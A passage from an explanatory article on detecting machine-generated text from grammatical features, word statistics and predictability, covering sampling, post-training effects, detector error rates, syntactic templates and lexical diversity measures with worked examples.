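# Detecting machine-generated text from its grammar and word statistics

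## What the signals are and what a detector has to decide

Detecting machine-generated text means judging from the wording alone whether a language model or a person produced it. Teachers, journal editors and people who assemble training data for new models want such judgements, and they usually have only the text to go on. The work borrows from stylometry, the measurement of writing style by counting features of a text, which scholars applied to questions of authorship long before language models existed. Unlike a person's, a language model's procedure for producing text is publicly known, and it gives reasons to expect traces in the grammar, the word frequencies and the predictability of the text.

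### How a language model writes

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps (the bar means "given"):

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

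Suppose that after "The council approved the" a model gives "plan" a probability of 60%, "budget" 30% and "goat" 10%. Sampling from these probabilities unchanged would produce "goat" one time in ten. Developers often adjust the probabilities before sampling, and *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) describes the common methods. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so at T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At p = 0.9, it keeps "plan" and "budget" and removes "goat".

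The effect of such trimming accumulates over a few hundred tokens. Dubois and colleagues had a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, write counterparts to 2,000 human texts and then compared their perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a given language model, on average per token. Perplexity was 14.3 for the human texts, 4.1 for the model's texts at temperature 0.7, and 38.1 for the model's texts with no adjustment. The predictability of machine text therefore depends on how its tokens are sampled. *DetectGPT* (2023), an early paper on detection, explains that trimming generally matters because cutting off improbable tokens raises the average likelihood of a model's output under that same model.

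Trimming also changes word frequencies. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) compared several ways of drawing tokens from GPT-2. Keeping only the k likeliest tokens severely changed the overall token frequencies, and classifiers detected the resulting text most easily, while human readers had trouble detecting it. A slight shortage of rare words across a page is much harder for a reader to notice than an error in logic.

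### What post-training changes

A base model is trained only to continue text, which pushes it towards human frequencies. But the assistants people use also go through post-training. They are trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), usually trained on ranked pairs of answers, and often trained on tasks with checkable solutions.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the results with what the human had written next. The instruction-tuned models, those that had been through post-training, used present participial clauses ("…, leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations, nouns built from verbs or adjectives such as "development", at one and a half to two times the human rate.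 GPT-4o wrote "camaraderie" 162 times as often as humans did. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates. They share their earlier training with the tuned versions, so the difference most likely arose in post-training.

Raters' preferences are one plausible cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews research finding that people who rank answers tend to favour those to which a base model already assigns high probability, even among equally correct answers. A model trained on the rankings learns the same preference. But most of the drift can occur before any training on rankings. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of open models through their training stages and used an unrelated base model to measure how surprising the short stories from each stage were. After post-training, the stories were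 7 to 9% less surprising per token in the OLMo-2 family and 24 to 25% less in the Zephyr family, and nearly all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning. The study used only ten story prompts, though the direction held in at least eight of them at every stage.

Post-training may make a model's word use more or less like human usage, depending on which words are counted. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) had six model families complete the second halves of medical abstracts. When all words were counted, the instruction-tuned models were closer to human usage than their base versions in five of the six families. When only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted, the order reversed in four. The models always generated the most likely token, which may have hurt the base models, so this result conflicts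 less with that of Reinhart and colleagues than it appears to.

A model's output can become narrower in meaning without becoming narrower in wording. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers to each prompt at successive training stages of one model family, Olmo 3. The average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to about 0.12 in the finished models, while variety of wording held steady or rose. On story prompts, one finished model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, even as its stories grew far more alike in content. This similarity is easy to see across all sixteen answers but cannot be seen from one alone.

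### One passage, three kinds of signal

Here is an invented passage of 21 words:

> The council approved the flood barrier on Tuesday, highlighting the crucial role of community collaboration. Afterwards somebody's dog ate the minutes.

A grammatical measurement records the classes of words and how they are linked, but not what they mean. A tagging program labels "the crucial role of community collaboration" as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, noun, noun. A researcher can then check whether that sequence recurs more often across a collection than it does in human writing. A parser, which works out how words depend on each other, also identifies that "highlighting" begins a participial clause attached to "approved". The sentence about the dog has a subject, a verb, an object and one adverb.

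Word statistics count words and ignore their order. "Highlight", "crucial" and "role" are among the words that Juzek and colleagues found instruction-tuned models overusing in abstracts. The passage has 18 different words out of 21, because "the" occurs four times. A detector can use such counts to compute how varied a text's vocabulary is and how evenly the text uses those words.

A word's predictability depends on the words before it. After "the crucial role", nearly any language model will put most of its probability on "of". After "somebody's dog ate the", "homework" is much more likely than "minutes". Replacing "minutes" with "homework" would preserve the grammar and barely change the word counts, but it would make the passage noticeably more predictable. Shuffling all 21 words would keep the word counts the same but destroy the grammar and make the passage much less predictable.

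None of this proves that a model wrote the passage. A press officer could have written the first sentence, and a model can easily mention a dog. The habits also vary with the model and the material. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, a survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), covers 44 studies, of which 25 used GPT-3.5 and only nine reported more than one prompt. Almost all the studies that measured variety of vocabulary found less of it in AI text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) examined eight newer open models and found more variety in AI text.

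Developers insert watermarks on purpose, whereas all the signals above are by-products of how models learn and write.

### From signals to a verdict

Detectors come in four kinds. The first uses counted features, such as the rate of participial clauses, which a researcher chooses and a simple classifier weighs. The second computes a probability score, which measures how likely the text's tokens are under a reference language model, and usually needs no labelled examples. The third is a trained detector, a neural network that learns which features to use from texts labelled human or machine. The fourth is a model judge, a general-purpose language model that is asked whether a human or a machine wrote the text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest current models can answer this question from a single text.

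Whatever the kind, the verdict can be wrong in two directions, and the costs are seldom equal. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on 66 grammatical and lexical features to sort texts from seven sources, one human and six machine. It let 4.2% of the machine texts pass as human and labelled 9.8% of the human texts as machine-written. Scaled to 1,000 texts from each source, those rates give these counts:

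| | Flagged as machine | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 5,748 | 252 | 6,000 |
| Human texts | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, here 5,748 out of 6,000, or 95.8%. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags, here 98 out of 1,000, or 9.8%. Accuracy is the share of all texts, machine and human, that it classifies correctly, here 6,650 out of 7,000, or 95%.

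This classifier is 95% accurate, but it would wrongly flag almost one in ten people who wrote their own text. Those errors barely lower its overall accuracy because six-sevenths of the test texts came from machines. A rule that flagged every text would be 86% accurate on the same material, even though it would wrongly flag every human writer. When a flag could be used to accuse a student, the false positive rate is therefore the first figure to check. How likely a flagged person is to have used a machine also depends on how common machine text is where that person writes.

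Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. If three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.6 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the machine texts and wrongly flags one human text. Raising the threshold to 0.65 catches the same two machine texts and flags neither human text. Raising it to 0.8 misses another machine text, with no false flags left to remove. On real data the score distributions overlap more smoothly, and nearly every increase in the threshold that reduces false flags also lets more machine text through.

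AUROC evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. In the example, the machine text scores higher in five of the six machine–human pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Dubois and colleagues found that the AUROC of some detectors fell from 0.99 to 0.01 when only the method of drawing tokens changed. At 0.01, the score still separated the texts almost perfectly, but the human texts scored higher.

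AUROC can mislead when a detector is used to accuse someone, because it covers every threshold, including impractical ones that would flag half of all human writers. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch little machine-generated text at a threshold strict enough to be fair, so careful studies also report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

### Which question is the score answering?

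So far the decision has been between human and machine, but many texts now combine the two. AI-generated text is worded by a model from a prompt, while AI-edited text is written by a person and then revised by a model. A teacher may forbid AI-generated text but allow AI-edited text.

Shan and colleagues tested whether counted features place text on a single scale from human to machine, with edited text somewhere in the middle. They used about 45,000 human and generated texts and 273,420 edited ones. A classifier with 14 features separated generated from human text with an AUROC of 0.97 and generated from edited text with 0.98, but edited from human text with only 0.80. EditLens, a detector trained to measure editing, scored 0.97 on edited against human text but 0.85 on edited against generated text. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.99 for edited against generated text and 0.94 for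 edited against human text, which is slightly worse than EditLens alone.

The features explain some of this. Generated text had higher entropy than human text (it used its words more evenly), whereas editing slightly lowered entropy. The most consistent effect of editing was a fall in the proportion of content words, which was very large by the usual standard. But Shan and colleagues measured that fall by comparing each edited text with its own original. A detector never has the original, so it must compare the edited text with the work of human writers in general. Those writers differ a good deal among themselves, and much of the contrast disappears in that comparison.

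Other signals do vary roughly by degree. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) scored texts with a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The classifier had learned only from human and machine labels, yet its scores rose with the strength of the editing. That looks like a counterexample, at least for signals of that type, but it does not reduce editing to one quantity. *MixDetect* (2026) separates how much of a text the model edited from how heavily it edited those parts, and a complete rewrite of one paragraph can yield the same total amount of editing as a light polish of ten.

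Identifying which model wrote a text is harder still, and the difficulty depends heavily on whether the detector has a list of candidate models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports very high accuracy for classifiers trained on the outputs of the candidate models. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by changing both the domain (the kind of text) and the model version between training and testing, and their method named the right source 74% of the time. *Frontier models need only one text* tested model judges without a list. The three strongest recognized almost every text by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as machine-written but attributed it to Anthropic's Claude.

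*Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) and *Triospect* (2026) both treat a text as content (its ideas) plus expression (its wording), either of which may come from a person or a model. One person might work out an argument alone and have a model word it, while another takes a model's argument and writes it up by hand. Grammar, word counts and predictability mostly measure expression, so they might lead a detector to flag the first person and clear the second, even though only the first did the thinking. Both papers try to address this by describing content and expression separately, for instance by restating a text's ideas in plain, neutral language before scoring them, but a score for content is still an inference from the finished text.

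An editor who wants to estimate what share of last year's 10,000 submissions came from models can tolerate errors on individual texts if the error rates are known, since the editor isn't accusing anyone. But the editor can't simply count the flagged texts, because at the false positive rate in the table above, about 980 submissions would be flagged even if none were machine-written.

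## Measuring grammar: word classes, sentence structure and repeated patterns

Before a researcher can count constructions, software must label the words, and any error in the labels carries over into the counts. A tagger gives each word a word-class label, called a part-of-speech tag. Most of the studies below use spaCy, a free program whose standard English tags distinguish, for example, singular from plural nouns and past-tense verbs from present participles. spaCy's parser also labels the links between words, called dependency relations. In "The council approved the flood barrier", "council" is the subject of "approved" and "barrier" is its object. The researcher then writes a rule for each construction, such as a present participle that modifies another verb, and a program counts the matches.

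Longer texts usually contain more of any given feature, so the count has to be divided by the text's length. Three participial clauses in 600 words is a rate of 5 per 1,000 words. The 21-word passage about the flood barrier has one, a rate of 48 per 1,000, but that figure is useless because a passage that short can only score 0, 48, 95 and so on.

Most parsers are statistical and return some analysis for any string, even a garbled one. Ahmed and Hammond (2026), in *Dependency AI*, caution that parsing may get worse on noisy text, informal writing and languages with few resources. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, expect more tagging errors where a text contains a second language. Reinhart and colleagues took one of their two collections from a corpus that drops ten words in every 200 for copyright reasons. This leaves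 broken sentences, so they built a second collection without the gaps. Such errors may not affect human and machine text equally. People probably produce more typos, slang and fragments than models do, so part of a measured difference may come from how often the parser failed.

Failures are easier to see with a hand-built grammar such as the English Resource Grammar, which gives no analysis for a string that its rules do not allow. Linguists have developed this grammar for over two decades, and it covers about 94% of well-edited English. However, grammars this large exist for only a few languages.

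### Constructions that models overuse

Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 features from a list that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to compare kinds of text. The list covers both grammar and rhetoric, including passives, nominalisations, relative clauses, hedges, average word length and verbs of thinking. Their collection covered academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs and scripts, and included only the 8,290 texts for which all six models gave a usable continuation.

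Besides participial clauses and nominalisations, the instruction-tuned models overused "that" clauses as subjects ("That the plan failed surprised nobody") and phrases joined by "and". GPT-4o used the passive without an agent about half as often as people did. Other patterns differed between model families. GPT-4o tended not to join whole clauses with "and" and tended to use softeners such as "barely", while the Llama models showed the opposite tendencies. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

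Reinhart and colleagues' seven-way classifier was a random forest, which takes the vote of many decision trees. It correctly identified the source of 66% of texts, against 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. When it only had to separate human text from one model's, it was typically 93 to 98% accurate. A simpler classifier that adds up weighted features did about as well on the tuned models but was only about 75% accurate on the base models. Base models are therefore hard to recognise from any single feature, and much of the evidence is in combinations of features.

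Accuracy fell sharply when Reinhart and colleagues tested the classifiers on abstracts by GPT-3.5, a model and a kind of text that were both absent from their training data. Classifiers trained on text from tuned models still did better than chance, so tuned models do share some patterns. Those trained on text from base models scored 50%, the same as guessing.

Later work on other models and registers (kinds of text) mostly finds the same two main features. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports more present participial clauses and nominalisations in model text than in human text for every model and register tested, except for the Qwen models in creative writing. Several other patterns appeared in only one register, such as split infinitives in academic writing. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that many recent models overuse constructions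 that readers find hard to process.

Studies of grammar in AI text agree less than their number suggests. Of the 44 studies in the survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 40 looked at grammar, and 40 used English. Several found more nouns, determiners, prepositions and coordinating conjunctions in AI text, and fewer adverbs. There was little consensus on whether models write longer or shorter sentences, and two studies contradicted each other on numerals. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024), however, found that people used more nouns and adjectives than the models, and fewer pronouns, in the news text it examined.

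### When the participles point the other way

The same news data produced the most awkward result for anyone who treats participial clauses as a mark of the machine. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, parsed it with the English Resource Grammar. Six base models from 2023 had received headlines from the New York Times, each with the first three words of the article, and had written the rest of the opening paragraph. These are some of the counts in 25,000 sentences from each side:

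| Construction | Human | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Participial clause ("having tried that, …") | 1,736 | 1,116 |
| Nouns joined without an article ("author and commentator") | 311 | 117 |
| Relative clause | 4,929 | 6,721 |
| Question | 268 | 428 |
| Sentence opening with a conjunction ("But the observation suits him.") | 939 | 2,076 |

The journalists used over 50% more participial clauses per sentence than the models, partly because their sentences were longer. Counting per word would narrow this gap, but it would also widen the models' lead in relative clauses and questions.

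The more likely explanation is that these were base models. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, the base versions of Llama 3 were also close to human rates. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, provides further evidence. It repeated the news comparison with instruction-tuned models and articles from 2025, and found that participial phrases were among the constructions that most distinguished the models from the journalists. The journalists' grammar had hardly changed between the two comparisons, so a shift in news style cannot explain the reversal. However, the prompt had also changed, because tuned models need instructions and these were told to write as a professional journalist. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of post-training.

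Both studies also measured how evenly a text spreads over the available constructions, with the Shannon index:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a construction's share of all the constructions in the text. Two constructions used equally often give H = 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. Zamaraeva and colleagues found an H of 3.34 for the journalists and 3.22 to 3.28 for the models. Raising e to the power of H gives the number of equally common constructions that would have the same variety, which is about 28 for the journalists and 25 to 27 for the models. The gap is small but statistically reliable. Gude and colleagues tested tuned models, which scored lower still. They suggest that newer models avoid names, dates and measurements, perhaps out of caution about facts, and so lose the constructions that go with them.

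The comparison between individual writers matters more for detection. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared, in pairs, the grammatical profiles of the twelve journalists with more than 100 sentences each. The journalists differed more from one another than they did from a model, and the models hardly differed among themselves. The pattern held with samples of equal size. A model's grammar therefore resembles that of an average journalist, and a text can differ greatly from the human average just because its author has strong habits.

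### One assignment, before and after ChatGPT

*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applied Biber's features to 1,619 reports written between 2021 and 2025 in an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University. Students chose from the same four datasets throughout. The study also included 278 articles by professional statisticians. Its machine text came from four models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were given academic articles to continue.

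A classifier learned to distinguish machine text, expert writing and student reports written before ChatGPT. It sorted 99.46% of the test texts correctly, with eight errors in 1,470, and mistook no student report for machine text. This accuracy overstates how well grammar identifies machine text. The students were explaining a regression on bicycle hire or housing, while the models were continuing journal articles, so the classifier could succeed largely by telling the two tasks apart. For example, first-person pronouns were among the strongest signs of a student report, but people naturally use them when describing their own analysis. A fair test would need machine-written answers to the same assignment.

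The comparison over time is stronger evidence, because the assignment stayed fixed. Colando and colleagues expressed each change in standard deviations of the earlier reports. Between 2021–2022 and 2024–2025, present participles rose by 0.93, average word length by 0.89, adjectives before nouns by 0.50 and nominalisations by 0.41. The four largest shifts were all towards features of the machine text, while features typical of the experts' writing, such as passives without an agent, became rarer. First-person pronouns fell by 0.28, and AI editing produces a similar loss, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

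The changes were uneven within the reports. Colando and colleagues split each report into fifths and computed the probability that each part belonged with the pre-ChatGPT student reports. After ChatGPT's release, the average fell from 75% to 61% for the last fifth, roughly the discussion, but only from 97% to 94% for the middle fifth. For the first fifth, roughly the introduction, it fell from 33% to 27%. The classifier had been trained on whole reports rather than separate sections, and it gave introductions a low average probability even before ChatGPT, so it could easily have misclassified a single introduction from 2021.

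Colando and colleagues think the most likely cause is that students consulted language models, though students may also have absorbed the style from what they read. Because the researchers have no record of who used a model, they can show that writing in the course changed across hundreds of reports taken together, but they cannot identify which reports a model helped to write.

### Repeated sequences of tags

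A researcher can also look for repetition without deciding beforehand which constructions matter. Shaib and colleagues replaced every word with its part-of-speech tag and searched for recurring tag sequences. A syntactic template is a sequence that appears at least τ times in a collection, where τ is a threshold the researcher sets. They looked at sequences of four to eight tags and kept the 100 most frequent. In the movie reviews they studied, the rarest of those 100 occurred four times.

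Take an invented collection of four short reviews, with templates of six tags and τ = 2:

- "The film is a warm and funny portrait."
- "The plot is a slow but clever puzzle."
- "Nobody laughed."
- "My sister left before the end."

The first two reviews share only the words "the", "is" and "a", but their tags are identical: determiner, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun. These eight tags contain three overlapping sequences of six. Each sequence occurs in both reviews, so the collection has three templates, even though they all come from one shared sentence pattern. The template rate is the share of texts with at least one template, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. The number of templates per word is the total number of template occurrences divided by the total number of words, here 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25.

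The third measure is how much a collection's tags shrink when they are joined into one file and compressed with gzip, an ordinary program that replaces repeated strings with short references. It needs no list of templates. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. A file of 60,000 characters that shrinks to 10,000 has a ratio of 6, and a higher ratio means more repetition.

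Shaib and colleagues had nine models write summaries of movie reviews, medical evidence and news, 500 of each, and compared them with summaries by people. These are the results for templates of six tags:

| | Movie reviews | Medical evidence | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries with a template | 46% | 83% | 36% |
| Model summaries with a template | 89–100% | 67–100% | 83–97% |
| Templates per word, human | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.013 |
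| Templates per word, models | 0.041–0.151 | 0.011–0.052 | 0.024–0.042 |
| Compression ratio, human | 5.31 | 5.63 | 5.33 |
| Compression ratio, models | 6.11–6.87 | 6.10–7.82 | 5.59–6.65 |

The models' higher template rates partly reflect length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The human movie summaries averaged 25 words and GPT-4o's averaged 204, but GPT-4o had almost the same number of templates per word as people did (0.041 against 0.040). In medical evidence, seven of the nine models had fewer templates per word than the human authors, who were writing to strict guidelines and reused phrases such as "There is insufficient evidence to support". News was the only task in which every model clearly exceeded the human rate per word. Compression gave the most consistent result, with every model's summaries more repetitive than the human ones in all three tasks,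 and also more repetitive than the much longer human texts they summarised.

Changing the sampling settings barely changed how often templates appeared in summaries. Shaib and colleagues ran OLMo-7B, an open model, under ten settings, ranging from always choosing the most likely token to the default sampling. The share of its movie summaries containing a template stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%, and the number of templates per word stayed between 0.039 and 0.043. Dubois and colleagues found that perplexity depends heavily on sampling. Grammar may therefore be a more reliable signal than perplexity when the sampling settings are unknown. The evidence is limited because none of the ten settings made the model more random than its default, and a rate so close to 100% has little room to rise. Rewording the instructions had a slightly larger effect, changing the nine models' rates by 3 to 9 percentage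 points.

OLMo's training data are public, so Shaib and colleagues also searched them for the templates. They tagged a random 10 billion tokens of the pre-training data and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six tags. The list contained 75% of the model's templates, but only 34% of random non-template sequences. (The paper's abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the second figure as the share for human-authored text.) The templates were also much more common in the data, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the non-template sequences. The first saved version of the model, after 4 billion tokens of training, already predicted text that matched templates much better than other text.

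They conclude from this that models learn their templates in pre-training and that later training does not overwrite them. However, part of the match is built into the method, because a template is by definition a frequent sequence, and a sequence that is frequent in one collection of English will often be frequent in another. Templates from human summaries would have made a better comparison. The result is also consistent with the finding that post-training creates much of the excess in participles and nominalisations. A base model can learn a pattern from its training data and use it at a human rate until later training makes the model use it more often.

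Shaib and colleagues do not claim that templates can detect AI text, and templates would be hard to use that way in practice. They are patterns repeated across a collection of texts, and a teacher with one essay has no collection to search. The teacher could check the essay against a list of templates from known model output, but many of those templates would also be common in human writing.

### A detector that sees only the links

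Ahmed and Hammond built a detector, DependencyAI, that uses less information than any of the studies above. It keeps only the dependency relation labels, in order, and discards the words and the connections between them. "The council approved the barrier" becomes determiner, subject, root, determiner, object. The method counts single labels and neighbouring pairs, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and feeds the weighted counts to a classifier built from decision trees.

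The texts came from M4GT-Bench, a public collection of human and machine writing in several domains and languages. Ahmed and Hammond trained and tested a classifier separately in each language to distinguish human from machine text. Its accuracy was 98.0% in English, 97.9% in German, 96.9% in Italian, 99.5% in Russian and 92.7% in Chinese. For comparison, they also trained XLM-R, a neural network that takes the full text as input. It was less accurate in English, German and Russian but more accurate in Italian and Chinese. The classifier's results are striking because it used only the names of grammatical links, so it could not rely on words that appear more often in machine text.

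In English, the most useful relation for detection was "dep", the label for a link that the parser could not classify, often next to punctuation or an adjective. The position of the subject came second. "Dep" was also the strongest feature in Russian, while punctuation ranked first in Italian and discourse markers ranked first in Chinese. The "dep" result is hard to interpret because, as Ahmed and Hammond note, the label may mark either unusual constructions or the limits of the parser. If the human texts contained more typing errors, stray headings or odd line breaks, the parser would have failed on them more often, and the detector could have scored well by recognising untidy text. Repeating the test after cleaning the human and machine texts in the same way would help to settle this.

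A harder task was to name the source among people and six models, most of them from 2022 and 2023. With all domains in the training data, DependencyAI was right for 88.9% of texts, against 97.0% for RoBERTa, another neural network that reads the words. Ahmed and Hammond then left one domain at a time out of the training data and tested on it:

| Domain left out of training | DependencyAI, share correct |
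|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 61% |
| Reddit posts | 61% |
| Student essays | 59% |
| How-to guides | 44% |
| Wikipedia | 34% |
| Research papers | 29% |

Guessing among seven sources would give about 14%. RoBERTa also fell, to between 37% and 78%, so the loss is not limited to grammar. On research papers, the detector wrongly attributed the text to Dolly-v2, an early open model, in 87% of its errors, and on Wikipedia it did so in 70%. It had apparently learned to associate an informational style with that model. On how-to guides, two-thirds of the errors were machine text labelled as human. In a new domain, a detector can therefore mostly flag human text as machine-written or mostly miss machine text, and a user who has no labelled texts from that domain cannot tell which to expect.

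### How much a count proves

Suppose a construction occurs 2 times per 1,000 words in human text and 6 times per 1,000 words in machine text. If it appears twice in a 300-word text, how strongly does that suggest that a machine wrote the text?

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes how often an event occurs when each occurrence is independent and the average rate is known. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k cases is

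P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

In 300 words the expected number is 0.6 for a human and 1.8 for a machine. Dividing the machine's probability of two cases by the human's cancels k! and leaves

(1.8 / 0.6)² × e^(−(1.8 − 0.6)) = 9 × 0.301 ≈ 2.7

The evidence favours machine authorship by 2.7 to 1, which is weak. With one case instead of two, the ratio would be 0.9, which is practically no evidence either way.

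A 3,000-word text with 18 cases has about the same rate. The expected numbers are 6 and 18, so the ratio is 3¹⁸ × e^(−12), or about 2,380 to 1. Weak evidence now looks like proof only because the text is longer.

The second figure is far too high, partly because the cases are not independent. Someone who has just written one participial clause may well write another in the next sentence, and a list of similar items can contain five. If the construction always came in pairs, the 18 cases would amount to nine independent events, and the ratio would drop to the square root of 2,380, about 49 to 1.

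The model also assumes that all humans use the construction at the same rate, but the twelve journalists' rates varied widely. Suppose 99 in 100 human writers use it 2 times per 1,000 words and the hundredth uses it 6 times, as the machine does. The ratio for the short text stays at about 2.7, but the ratio for the long text falls from 2,380 to 96. More text cannot raise it above 100, because even a precisely measured rate of 6 per 1,000 fits both the machine and the hundredth writer.

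The two rates also have to be right for the text being tested, because they depend on the models, prompts and domains they came from and on the parser that counted the construction. If people writing this kind of text use the construction 4 times per 1,000 words, the expected human count in 3,000 words is 12 and the ratio is 3.7 to 1, even if each use is independent of the others. Combining several features raises the problem of independence again. A noun-heavy style brings more nominalisations, longer words and more adjectives together, so multiplying a separate ratio for each would count one habit three times.

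## Measuring word frequencies and variety

Counting words is simpler than counting constructions because it needs no parser, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a word and when to treat two words as the same. Shan and colleagues ignored capital letters and counted punctuation marks as words. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) treated all forms of a word, such as "run" and "ran", as one word. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different numbers for the same text, so values from different studies are rarely comparable.

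### The main measures

The invented text "The dog saw the cat. The cat saw the dog." has ten words, but only four different ones.

| Measure | How to compute it | First sentence | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | different words ÷ all words | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
| Moving-window ratio | average type-token ratio of every run of five consecutive words | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.92 | 1.92 |
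| Lexical density | content words ÷ all words | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |

In linguistics, a type is a distinct word and a token is any occurrence of a word, so "token" in the type-token ratio doesn't mean the unit that a language model reads. Entropy is the Shannon index from the comparison of journalists' grammar, applied to words and calculated with base-2 logarithms. In its formula, p is one word's share of the text, 0.4 for "the" and 0.2 for each of the others. Four equally common words would give an entropy of 2, the maximum for four words. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

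The second sentence is as varied as the first, yet adding it halves the type-token ratio. Words repeat more as a text gets longer, so the ratio falls with length. Entropy stays the same here only because the second sentence repeats the first one's words in the same proportions. In real writing, new words continue to appear, and entropy rises with length. It cannot exceed log₂ of the number of words, which is 6.6 for a text of 100 words and 8.6 for one of 400.

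### How length misleads

Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, counted the words in two memoirs, one by the American historian Henry Adams and one by ChatGPT, and in two collections of eight million words each:

| Text | All words | Different words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams's memoir (excerpt) | 31,002 | 4,666 | 0.151 |
| ChatGPT's memoir | 31,147 | 2,316 | 0.074 |
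| Human collection | 8,000,010 | 122,758 | 0.015 |
| Machine collection | 8,000,005 | 46,260 | 0.006 |

At equal length, the human writing has two to three times as many different words as ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT's memoir has almost five times the human collection's ratio of different words to total words, because it is much shorter. This ratio can easily make a short machine-written answer seem more varied in vocabulary than a long student essay.

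One remedy is the moving window. Kendro and colleagues used windows of 50 words, so texts of 250 and 2,500 words get scores on the same scale. Another is MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity". A program recomputes the type-token ratio after each word. When the ratio falls to a threshold, usually 0.72, the program records how many words that took and starts a new count. MTLD is roughly the average length of these stretches, so a text that reaches the threshold every 80 words scores about 80. In the example about the dog and the cat, the ratio first drops below 0.72 at the sixth word.

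Neither remedy detects repetition over long distances. Repeating the same stock phrase every 200 words barely lowers a text's variety score when the score is measured over 50-word windows.

"Burstiness" has several meanings, so a claim that human writing is "burstier" means little without a formula. Linguists often use the word for the tendency of a word to cluster, so that one mention of "barrier" makes another likely soon afterwards. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) defines it as the variance of sentence lengths. Shan and colleagues use it for how unevenly a text uses its different words, measured as the standard deviation of their counts divided by the average count. Shuffling a text's words would destroy any clustering but leave Shan and colleagues' measure unchanged.

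### Comparing whole frequency profiles

None of these measures records which words a text uses. Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002 for questions of authorship, compares two texts on the most frequent words in a collection. These are mostly words such as "the", "of" and "but", rather than conspicuous ones such as "delve". For each word, the researcher first works out how unusual its rate is in each text:

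z = (rate in the text − average rate in the collection) ÷ standard deviation in the collection

Delta is then the average difference between the two texts' z-scores, ignoring the sign:

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |z(A) − z(B)|

Suppose a collection averages 60 uses of "the" per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 10, and 30 uses of "of", with a standard deviation of 5. Text A has rates of 70 and 30, so its z-scores are 1 and 0. Text B has rates of 50 and 35, so its z-scores are −1 and 1. The differences are 2 and 1, and Delta is their average, 1.5. A common variant, cosine Delta, treats each text's z-scores as an arrow and measures the angle between the two. The angle depends on which words each text favours or avoids, and how strongly compared with its other words, but not on the overall size of its z-scores.

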